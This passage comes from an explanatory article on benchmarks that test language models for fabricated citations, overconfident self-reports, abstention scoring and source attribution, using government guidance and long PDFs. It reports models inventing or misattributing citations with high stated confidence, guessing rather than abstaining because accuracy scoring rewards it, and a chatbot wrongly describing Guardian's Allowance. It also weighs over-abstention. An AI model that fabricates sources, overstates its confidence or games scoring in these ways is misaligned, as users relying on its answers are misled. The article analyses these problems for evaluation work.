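The models in Alrajeh's test also output confidence scores, on a scale up to 1. If these scores were well calibrated, answers with a score of 0.9 would be right about 90% of the time. The responses that Alrajeh counts as fabricated had an average score of 0.91, only slightly below the 0.95 for correct ones. Of the 90 fabrications, 82 (91%) had a score of 0.8 or more, so a user who discarded every answer below 0.8 would have caught only eight. A stricter cut-off would catch more but also discard many correct answers.

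When a model states its confidence, that statement is also generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, "not how often they are right ...", according to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026). Other studies have found the same overconfidence on general questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a study in which every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

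Adjusting a model's internal components may partly fix the problem. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two models and traced inflated confidence to a small group of these components. Adjusting them while the model was answering made its stated confidence much more accurate. Ordinary chatbot users can't do this. They can treat low stated confidence as a reason to check a citation, but they can't rely on high confidence in place of checking.

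### Looking up every article number

Alrajeh proposes that software check each cited article number against the official text before the user sees the answer, just as the study's automatic scorer does. Alrajeh argues that this would turn nearly all the fabrications into warnings and require almost no extra resources.

Software that checks a real user's answer can't do what the scorer does, because it has only the law and no answer key. The scorer's key lists Article 29 as the correct citation for a question about transfers abroad. The software can detect that Article 57 doesn't exist and that Article 32 is repealed, but it will accept Article 13, which is a real article, even when it is the wrong one. Since most of the errors in this test were real articles, checking only the article numbers would miss most of them.

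The proposal works better if the software also displays the article, or at least its subject. Alrajeh plans to release an index that gives the subject of each article of the Saudi law in both languages. Somebody then has to compare the subject with the claim, which is a support check. The table applies both checks to some made-up answers about the Saudi law.

| Answer | Number check | Reading the article |
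|---|---|---|
| "Article 57 sets the 72-hour deadline" | Catches it | Not needed |
| "Article 32 covers data protection officers" | Catches it if the index marks repeals | Catches it |
| "Article 13 sets the 72-hour deadline" | Misses it | Catches it |
| "Article 20 sets the 72-hour deadline" | Misses it | Catches it only if the reader looks for a deadline |
| "There is no 72-hour deadline" | Has nothing to check | Has nothing to check |

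The fourth answer is the most misleading because Article 20 is about reporting breaches. A subject index would seem to confirm the citation, and only the full text shows that the article doesn't contain the deadline. The last answer is false but cites nothing, so a citation check can't catch it. An answer that cites the right article but misreads it would also pass a check of the article number.

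If a model cites "Article 24" of the law for the deadline, the software will show a rule about credit data. The user may conclude that the model made up the deadline, when it only named the wrong document. To prevent this, the software would need to search the Regulation too and keep the two texts separate. Alrajeh similarly argues that giving a model a search tool will not fix these errors unless the tool's collection records which text is the law, which is the regulation, and what has changed.

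Both texts must also be up to date. In April 2025 the Saudi regulator proposed changes to the Regulation. Al Tamimi & Company's *SDAIA’s Draft Amendments Redefining the Landscape of Data Protection Compliance* (2025) summarises them. One would add "Article 18 Repeated", an article on privacy policies. If that became law, software that accepted only whole numbers as article numbers would flag a correct citation to it as fabricated.

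## How "I don't know" is scored: two tests on government guidance

Most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same zero points as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. In the tenth, WildBench, an LLM judge marks replies to real users out of 10. The judge's instructions could lead it to give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a reply with factual errors a 5 or 6.

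### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. The tester first picks a confidence threshold, t, which is how likely an answer should be to be right before the model gives it. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

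p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of 0 gives the usual scoring.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with a threshold of 0.75, so each wrong answer costs 3 points.

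| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 |
| Model B | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55% | 55 − 3 × 5 = 40 |

A ranks first on accuracy and B ranks first on the penalised score, because B gave five fewer right answers but 35 fewer wrong ones. B wins under any penalty above a seventh of a point per wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 12.5%. A tester would prefer A only if they were willing to accept answers with a one-in-eight chance of being right.

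Testers can get the same ranking by rewarding abstentions instead. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, A scores 60 and B scores 55 + 40 × 0.75 = 85. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the paper published in Nature in 2026, uses this form because it is easier to explain.

The Nature version also reports results for two real models much like A and B. On the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 3, the scores per 100 questions would be about −210 for o4-mini and −46 for GPT-5-mini, so a model that abstained every time would beat both.

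The researchers then told both models that wrong answers would not be penalized. GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was therefore lower in the ordinary test because it guessed less often, and probably not because it was less able to answer correctly.

Scoring by accuracy can also make a useful precaution look harmful. In February 2026 the researchers had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its own two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated how the answers would be scored, the precaution raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero.

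Scores like these influence which models developers choose to release. Whether training itself rewards a model for inventing citations is a separate question.

### Why one score is not enough

Kalai and colleagues point out that no model can reach 100% accuracy on everything people ask, because some real questions have no answer. SQuAD 2.0 (2018), a reading test by Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, is the early template for testing such questions. Some of its questions can be answered from the accompanying Wikipedia paragraph, and others only seem to be answerable from it.

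Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions creates a new problem if the tester reports only one score. Suppose three chatbots take a test with 50 questions of each kind, and earn a point for each right answer to an answerable question and each abstention on an unanswerable one.

| Chatbot | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
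| Never abstains | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Abstains when unsure | 40 | 5 | 45 | 85 |

The chatbot that always abstains gets a higher total score than the one that gets the most answerable questions right, and it would score 100% on a test made only of unanswerable questions. Scoring the two kinds of question separately shows that it got none of the answerable ones right. It also shows that the third chatbot has an over-abstention rate of 10% (5 of 50) and answers 10% of the unanswerable questions. Alrajeh's test on the GDPR and Saudi law also reported its trap questions separately.

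Of two tests on government guidance, PolicyBench has only questions that a chatbot should decline, and CitizenQuery-UK has only questions with an answer.

### PolicyBench: taking the answer away

A government chatbot usually answers from a fixed collection of official documents, and sooner or later somebody asks about something the collection doesn't cover. To test this, one needs questions that the collection definitely can't answer. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, found a way to make them automatically. Foo and Khoo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Their software library, KnowOrNot, works in four steps:

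- A language model breaks the documents into single facts.
- It writes one question and answer for each fact.
- Filters remove questions that are too similar in wording or meaning, so that ideally only one entry in the collection can answer each question.
- The software asks each question after deleting its own entry from the collection.

Deleting the entry that contains the answer makes a question unanswerable. The chatbot is still given material on related subjects, as it would be when a real user asks about a gap in the documents. Nobody has to judge whether the chatbot should have abstained, because the answer was removed on purpose. However, the method depends on the filters catching any other entry that contains the answer. If they miss one, a chatbot that finds the answer there will lose marks for a correct reply.

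An example in the paper, from a small collection on space flight, shows how strict the test is. The model was asked which Apollo mission lasted longest and given entries on subjects such as the first Moon landing and the longest Space Shuttle flight. It correctly answered "Apollo 17", but none of the entries contained that answer, so it must have relied on memory. In this test it should have abstained. The people who run a policy chatbot don't know which of the model's answers from memory are correct, so they would rather it kept to the documents.

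Foo and colleagues used KnowOrNot to build PolicyBench, which has 331 questions on Singapore's immigration services, pension system, health insurance and driving rules. They tested one model, the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different instructions and ways of selecting material. Under the "basic" instruction, the model had to cite its sources and say when it found nothing relevant. Under the "conservative" instruction, it had to rely strictly on the material supplied and abstain if the answer wasn't there.

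Another model, GPT-4.1, judged the replies, using instructions that the team had refined against the verdicts of two human annotators. A reply counted as an abstention only if it explicitly declined to answer. GPT-4.1 compared every other reply with the deleted answer and rated it fully correct, partially correct or mostly incorrect. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of questions.

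| Instruction | Material supplied | Abstained | Fully or partially correct | Mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 6 | 78 | 247 |
| Basic | All remaining entries | 88 | 64 | 179 |
| Basic | Five most similar entries | 133 | 59 | 139 |
| Conservative | All remaining entries | 163 | 42 | 126 |
| Conservative | Five most similar entries | 201 | 43 | 87 |

Without any documents, GPT-4o answered 98% of the questions, and about three quarters of those answers were mostly incorrect. It abstained far more often when given related entries that didn't contain the answer, perhaps because they made it easier to detect that something was missing. The stricter instruction helped too. But even the most cautious setup produced 87 mostly incorrect answers, twice as many as the 43 that were correct or partially correct. If each mostly incorrect answer lost only 1 point and partially correct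 answers got full credit, this setup would score 43 − 87 = −44.

As a second check, Foo and colleagues had Gemini, connected to Google's search engine, judge the answers without access to the deleted ones. It still accepted 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual.

These scores are out of date because GPT-4o is now several generations old, but any organisation can still run the method on its own documents with the model it plans to use. PolicyBench measures only whether a model abstains when the answer is missing, so a chatbot that declined every question would get a perfect abstention rate. An organisation could correct for this by asking each question again with its entry restored and counting any abstention as an over-abstention.

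### CitizenQuery-UK: 22,000 questions from gov.uk

People in the UK also ask general chatbots about benefits, taxes or immigration, without any official documents attached. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested how well the answers agree with gov.uk, the government's main website. Several of them work at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a research organisation in London.

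The team downloaded 2,781 pages from gov.uk and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write nine questions and answers for each page. The model wrote each question as an imaginary person with an age, income, level of education and region, so that somebody with children might ask about childcare but a minor would not. People rarely write like a government website, so the team based the style of the questions on posts in online forums, mostly Reddit. After cleaning, they had 22,066 question-and-answer pairs. Three people checked the same sample of 100 pairs twice.

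The model under test answers from memory. Software then processes its answer in three steps.

A small classifier first decides whether the answer is an abstention. It counts replies that only point out a mistaken assumption in the question, but not answers that add a disclaimer or recommend an expert. Counting the former is questionable, because if a user asks for the deadline of a scheme that has closed, the most helpful reply is to say that it has closed. The classifier also wrongly labels about one valid answer in 150 as an abstention, so abstention rates below roughly 0.7% may be entirely due to these errors.

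The next step adapts FActScore, an established method for checking long answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, splits both the expected answer and the chatbot's answer into separate claims, so that a half-right sentence can earn partial credit. For example, "you must apply online within three months" contains two claims, one about how to apply and one about when. The same model then judges whether the expected answer supports each of the chatbot's claims.

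The score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the chatbot's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. If the expected answer has four claims and the chatbot makes six, three of which the judge accepts, precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/4. The F1 formula, also used in the Thai benchmark, then gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6. Verbosity is the number of claims the chatbot makes minus the number in the expected answer, here 6 − 4 = 2.

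Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models. The four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500 questions, and the others answered 7,355. The table gives results for questions asked without example answers.

| Model | Average score | Median score | Abstained | Verbosity (extra claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
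| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.829 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.797 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0.745 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

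None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. The averages are fairly close, and the ranking deserves little weight. Llama 3.1 8B, which placed third, was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers.

ChatGPT 5.2's median score was about 0.96, but its average was 0.81, so a minority of its answers must have scored very badly. A user can't tell whether the answer they received is one of them.

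The scores may also be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than gov.uk's version contained. If an expected answer has 10 claims, Haiku's would have about 27, and the judge would have to accept at least 21 of them as backed by those 10 for Haiku to score 0.87. Either the answers repeat themselves a lot or the judge is lenient. The formula doesn't penalize repetition, because it counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts. But when Majithia and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on a sample, they found only minor differences.

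When the team added three example answers to the prompt, six models gave shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute concluded in its announcement that forcing models to be concise makes them less accurate. That conclusion is too strong, because the drops were small, at most about 0.05, and nobody had told the models to be brief.

The same announcement describes some of the errors, including one about Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. GPT-OSS-20B answered that a carer could get it only as the guardian of a child who has died, and that receiving other benefits for the child ruled it out. The ODI says both statements are wrong. A carer who believed them might never apply, and benefits office staff would not know that a chatbot was the reason.

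CitizenQuery-UK tests whether a model's answers agree with official guidance. The software doesn't look up any law or web page that a model names, so a high score doesn't show that those references exist. The expected answers can also go out of date as the guidance changes, and a model that gives the new rule will then lose marks.

### Are low abstention rates a fault?

Kimi K2 abstained on 1.4% of questions, and it was the only model that abstained clearly more often than the classifier's error rate could explain. Majithia and colleagues see the low rates as a sign that models don't admit when they might be wrong. The ODI's summary describes the models as not "brave enough" to say so.

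But every question in the test has an answer on gov.uk, so a perfect model would never abstain, and strictly speaking every abstention is an over-abstention. The low abstention rates therefore can't show how the models would handle a question that gov.uk doesn't answer. They are worrying only when combined with the very low scores of some answers, because the models evidently kept answering when they had little correct information to give. A penalised score would have captured this. Majithia and colleagues remove abstentions before calculating the scores, so abstaining doesn't directly raise or lower a model's score.

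### An index that subtracts wrong answers

At least one public ranking already penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index based on 6,000 difficult questions from business, law, health, science and other fields. The models answer from memory, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Partially correct answers and abstentions count as zero.

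In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, with 36% of its answers right. Grok 4 and GPT-5 got 39% right but scored lower because they made more errors. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth.

Models have improved greatly since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. This version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the progress since 2025 is probably even greater than the two figures indicate.

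Those two figures also imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, since 79 − 12 = 67. The other 9% or so are abstentions and partially correct answers. Wrong answers therefore make up more than half of its responses that aren't fully correct. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. A model can lower its rate by abstaining, which is also the weakness of a test made only of unanswerable questions. LFM3-1.7B, apparently a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, very likely because it seldom attempts an answer.

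The choice of penalty matters even at the top of the ranking. Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 with a penalty of 3, but 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 with a penalty of 9, which is worse than abstaining on every question. A model told about the higher penalty might abstain more.

### How heavy should the penalty be?

The Open Data Institute argues that for questions about public services "no advice is better than bad advice", which supports a heavy penalty for bad advice. The argument is surely right for the carer asking about Guardian's Allowance, because an answer of "I don't know" would have led the carer to look elsewhere.

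The case against heavy penalties, which Majithia and colleagues make themselves, is that they encourage chatbots to abstain too often, and people who ask about government services usually need an answer. Without one, they have to find the information on their own, which is presumably what they were trying to avoid. People who struggle to read official English, or have nobody to ask, would lose the most.

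The penalty formula ignores this loss because it gives every abstention zero points. One can add it. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention costs the user a points, answering pays when

p > (L − a)/(L + 1)

With L = 3 and a = 0, the threshold is the familiar 75%. If the user loses 1 point by being left without an answer, it drops to 50%. An abstention with a link to the right gov.uk page or a helpline number hurts the user less than a bare "I don't know", so a chatbot that gives good referrals can be more cautious.

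Testers can meet this objection by setting the threshold according to the stakes instead of using one penalty for everything. The Nature version of Kalai and colleagues' paper contrasts a made-up explanation of an acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift. For a similar contrast in public services, suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of being right about a library's opening hours and the same chance of being right about the deadline for a benefits appeal. With a threshold of 0.5 for the opening hours, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, so the chatbot should answer. With a threshold of 0.9 for the deadline, answering earns 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point on average, so it should refer the user to the official page.

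This requires someone to decide how harmful an error would be. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to work out the real harm of every error. They suggest that testers state the threshold in the prompt and repeat the test at several thresholds, even if the values are arbitrary. A well-behaved model would answer freely when the penalty for errors is low and abstain more often as it rises.

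The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. When the stated threshold corresponded to a penalty of 3 or 9 and the models answered without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. These were leading models at the start of 2026, and newer ones may adjust better.

Outside a test, people who ask a chatbot about a tax deadline rarely say how sure it should be before answering. The company or government department that runs the chatbot then has to choose the confidence threshold, and would have to set it separately for questions about opening hours and appeal deadlines.

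## Does the cited passage support the answer? The CiteVQA test on long PDFs

The tests on government guidance score only the answer. Someone given the right deadline for a benefits appeal still needs a source that supports it before they can rely on it. Until 2023, checking whether a model's citations supported its answers mostly meant paying people to read them. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated this check with a benchmark called ALCE, introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*.

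### Scoring support sentence by sentence

In ALCE, a search tool supplies passages of 100 words, and the model writes an answer in which each sentence can cite up to three of them. A smaller language model called TRUE, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then compares each sentence with the passages it cites. Its verdicts produce two scores:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, read together, fully support. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.
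- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation fails if its sentence is not fully supported. It also fails if the passage cannot support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage.

In the Thai benchmark, precision and recall measured overlap with a court's citations, but here they measure support in the text.

Suppose a chatbot writes two sentences about Scottish freedom-of-information law. It first writes that a council has 20 working days to reply, citing section 10 of the Scottish Act. It then writes that the requester has 40 working days to demand a review, citing section 20 and the rule on historical records. The cited passages support both sentences, so recall is 2/2, or 100%. The rule on historical records supports neither sentence, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. If the chatbot had swapped the citations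 to section 10 and the rule on historical records, the first sentence would have no support. Recall would drop to 50% and precision to 33%, although the wording of the answer and the three sources would be the same.

The precision score is sometimes too harsh. If one sentence gives both deadlines and cites a leaflet that covers both, an extra citation to section 10 fails because it supports only half the sentence, even though a reader would probably welcome it.

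On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, ChatGPT's citations fully supported 51% of its sentences, and GPT-4's supported at most 49%. Gao and colleagues say that about half of the answers lack full support, but the score counts sentences, so the share of fully supported answers was presumably lower. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, ChatGPT reached 74%. TRUE agreed with human raters on about 85% of its recall verdicts and 78% of its precision verdicts.

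These results are now out of date. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1% on ALCE for the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models still state facts that the retrieved passages don't support. In *CAGE* (2026), these made up 38% of the facts in GPT-5.5's answers to ASQA questions and 41% of those in a Claude 4.6 model's answers. Some of these facts may be true and come from the models' memory, but a reader can't verify them from the passages.

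### Pointing to the exact table

A citation to a long PDF leaves the reader with many pages to search. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can point to the exact place that supports an answer. The benchmark has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs, 451 in English and 260 in Chinese, averaging 40.6 pages each. About half of the questions come with a single document and the rest with several.

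The model has to answer the question and mark its evidence. For each piece of evidence, it gives a page number and the coordinates of a box that should enclose one complete paragraph, table, figure or note.

An automated process produced the correct boxes. Software split each PDF into these elements, and language models such as Gemini 3 Flash grouped related ones, often from different pages. A model then wrote a question and answer based on them, following templates derived from existing question sets. The templates for government and law came from PolicyBench, the Singapore test. Ma and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer without any document.

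CiteVQA tested which elements mattered by hiding them one at a time. An element counted as "crucial evidence" if a strong model could no longer answer the question without it. CiteVQA dropped questions for which no single element was crucial. Experts reviewed 200 of the finished items and rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

Software compares each of the model's boxes with the correct ones by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. A result of at least 0.5 counts as a match. For example, two boxes that each have an area of 100 don't match if they overlap by 60 (60/140, or 0.43), but do if they overlap by 70 (70/130, or 0.54). Recall is the fraction of crucial elements that the model's boxes match.

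An LLM judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, also gives two marks from 0 to 5. One is for the answer, and the other is for how well the content of the model's boxes supports it, which the paper calls relevance. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) combines all three for each question:

SAA = 1 if answer ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6), otherwise 0

A correct answer that cites the wrong location therefore scores zero, unless the judge finds that the marked region still supports the answer. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated the difference between two values in a physics paper but matched only one of the two crucial elements. Its recall of 0.5 was too low to pass on its own, but the answer passed because the judge gave its evidence a 4 for relevance.

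### From 87 to 59

The table shows some of the 20 models that Ma and colleagues tested. "Right page" is the share of crucial-evidence pages that the model cited. The answer score is the judge's average mark, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Model | Answer score | Right page | Recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 91.8% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
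| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4% | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 90.3% | 27.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 69.3% | 18.2% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8% | 11.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9% | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1% | 1.0% | 7.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the best answers, scoring 87.1, but its score fell to 59.0 when the source also had to be right. The first figure is an average mark and the second is a percentage of questions, so the 28-point gap isn't the share of answers that were right but badly sourced. If every answer earned 4 out of 5, for example, the average would be 80, even though all of them would count as right.

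GPT-5.4's average of 87.1 equals about 4.36 out of 5, so if the judge gave whole marks, between 68% and 100% of its answers scored 4 or more. Since 59% of its answers passed SAA, roughly 13% to 41% of its right answers lacked an adequate citation.

Of the models' failures in SAA, 35% to 52% were right answers with evidence on the wrong page or in the wrong element, or with no box. Only 1% to 5% had a box on the right element but with inaccurate edges. The rest were wrong answers.

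The ranking isn't entirely fair to the open-weight models. They received page images that the testers had shrunk to fit, while the Gemini models received the original PDFs and GPT-5.4 received full-size images. Halving the number of pixels in Qwen3-VL-235B's images lowered its SAA from 22.5% to 11.8%, but its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8.

The LLM judge adds some uncertainty too. On 200 samples, its average marks were within 0.16 points of the human experts' averages. But the judge and the experts could still have disagreed on individual answers, and SAA depends on whether each mark reaches 4.

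None of the models in the table is among the strongest of late 2026. Later studies have used CiteVQA mainly to test new methods on smaller models, so they don't show how much the strongest models have improved. Evidence from other tests suggests that the problem persisted in models released after GPT-5.4. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports "citation faithfulness" scores of 0.417 for GPT-5.5 and 0.528 for Claude Opus 4.7 on scientific questions, though these scores are not comparable with SAA.

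### The wrong box around the right answer

One question GPT-5.4 failed was about the hourly rates of a technical lead and a programmer in each of a contract's five optional one-year extensions. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly and named the right table, "Contract Optional Years". But the answer scored zero because its citation box enclosed a different price table, with a rate of $145 where the right one has $170.

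It is hard to see how GPT-5.4 could have produced those ten rates without using the right table. The citation was still bad, because a reader who followed it would find prices that contradict the answer. The model probably made the mistake when it gave the table's coordinates.

*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested this explanation on six open-weight models, using 719 of CiteVQA's single-document questions. The models quoted their evidence word for word instead of drawing boxes, and a search tool then found the paragraph or table that best matched each quotation. Recall rose from at most 8% to between 26% and 47%, while answer quality hardly changed for most models.

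They also calculated the share of right answers that lacked adequate evidence, which can't be worked out from the fall from 87 to 59. It was 82% to 97% with boxes, depending on the model, and 39% to 65% with quotations. Much of the failure therefore came from the format, but a large part remained with quotations.

Some of the improvement also came from the search tool. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, it achieved a recall of 23% to 29%. With the models' quotations, recall was at most three points higher for two of the six models and 13 to 19 points higher for three others. The larger gains are stronger evidence that those three models had found the right passage.

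A correct answer can also have several valid sources. An annual report may give the same total in its summary, a table and an appendix. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a selected set of such cases. Hiding only the official evidence often left the answer unchanged because the model could read the fact elsewhere. In 41% to 56% of the cases, this made the official evidence look unnecessary, even though the answer changed when every copy was hidden.

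If the elements CiteVQA gathered for a question included two copies of a fact, hiding either one would make no difference, so neither would count as crucial and the question might be dropped. If the second copy was elsewhere in the PDF, the annotation would miss it, and a model that cited it would get no credit for recall. The relevance mark is meant to give such answers credit, which makes SAA fairer than recall alone. But the judge must also deduct marks for sloppy boxes, so this won't always work.

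### Did the source change the answer?

A support check doesn't show where an answer came from. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the ASQA questions from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Those passages fully supported 27% of the sentences, even though ChatGPT hadn't been given them.

To measure influence, one can remove a source and see whether the answer changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, do this with questions that require facts from two documents. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, receives ten documents and may cite two. The software removes one document at a time, has the model answer again, and calculates

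influence = 0.8 × change in the answer + 0.2 × change in the citations

The change in the answer is the share of all words in the two versions that appear in only one of them. If "both were American directors" becomes "both were American", one of the four words is gone, so the change is 0.25. With the same citations, influence is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Each document then gets one of four labels.

| | Influence above the cut-off | Influence below the cut-off |
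|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | "Hallucinated citation" |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

A "hallucinated citation" in this scheme is a real document, and it may fully support the answer. It is not a fabricated citation.

The paper's example is a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents. According to the removal test, one of the cited documents had little influence on the answer, while seven uncited documents did influence it.

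Faizan and Alharthi call this the citation-influence gap, but their example is weak evidence for it. The ten documents had an average influence of 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any of them changed nearly all the wording or citations. Even the cited document with "little" influence must have scored at least 0.65. The cut-off for counting as influential is normally the median, so about half the documents qualify whatever their scores. Since the model may cite only two of the ten, this cut-off will usually leave about three that count as influential but uncited.

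The full run of 7,405 questions did not include the removal test, because that test needs 11 answers per question. In the full run, 53.5% of answers were right. The citations scored 71.6%, but that score only compares document titles with the expected ones.

Other experiments show more convincingly that uncited material affects answers. In *AttriSwarm*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added 2 to 32 irrelevant pages to some CiteVQA questions. As the number rose, a small Qwen model cited more of the irrelevant pages and gave fewer right answers. Ma and colleagues gave four models only the relevant pages, which raised their answer scores by 2 to 5 points. Their experiment shows only that models answer better when they have less to search. It does not show that accurate sourcing directly improves answers, as The Decoder's news article *AI models often give the right answers* concludes.

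Someone checking a benefits deadline needs the cited page to support the answer, whether the model read that page before or after writing the sentence. An auditor who needs to know why a model recommended refusing a claim cares more about which sources influenced it. But removing one source to test its influence can mislead the auditor, because a document that determined the answer will seem to have had no influence if another document contains the same fact.

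### Three ways to match a quotation

The simplest way to compare a model's words with a source is to search for the exact quotation. In *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) found that this search often rejects genuine quotations, because software that extracts text from PDFs leaves hyphens at line breaks, puts spaces inside words and garbles joined letters. Similar extraction errors produced most of the "phantom" references in İlter's audit.

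Embedding similarity avoids that problem. It converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and accepts a quotation if its list is close enough to that of a passage in the source. But an invented quotation on the right subject can also be close enough. For example, "within 30 working days" closely resembles "within 20 working days" but gives a different time limit.

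Imran and Solanky therefore remove stray hyphens and spaces from both the quotation and the source, then look for an exact match. They tested eight models on 100 questions about scientific papers. The share of quotations found in the papers ranged from 70% for GPT-OSS-120B to 84.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 83.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.9%. Some of the quotations that weren't found may be light paraphrases or the result of remaining extraction errors, rather than inventions.

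LLM judges can handle paraphrase, but they don't always detect poor evidence. In the same test, a Gemini model scored the answers for factual accuracy, and all eight models averaged between 4.7 and 5 out of 5. An earlier version also had a judge rate how well the answers were grounded in the papers, and that judge gave every model a perfect 5 without having seen them.

A judge that reads the source does better, but how much better depends on the material. The judge in *AtomCite* (2026) was right about 92% of the time on the project's own test set and 70.2% of the time on an outside one, where it accepted only half of the citations it should have accepted.

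The table shows how each method would probably handle some made-up quotations from a guide that gives councils 20 working days to reply. The LLM judge in the last column can read the guide.

| Quotation | Exact match | Match after clean-up | Embedding similarity | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, but the PDF text has a stray hyphen | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Invented, with 30 days instead of 20 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Usually rejects |
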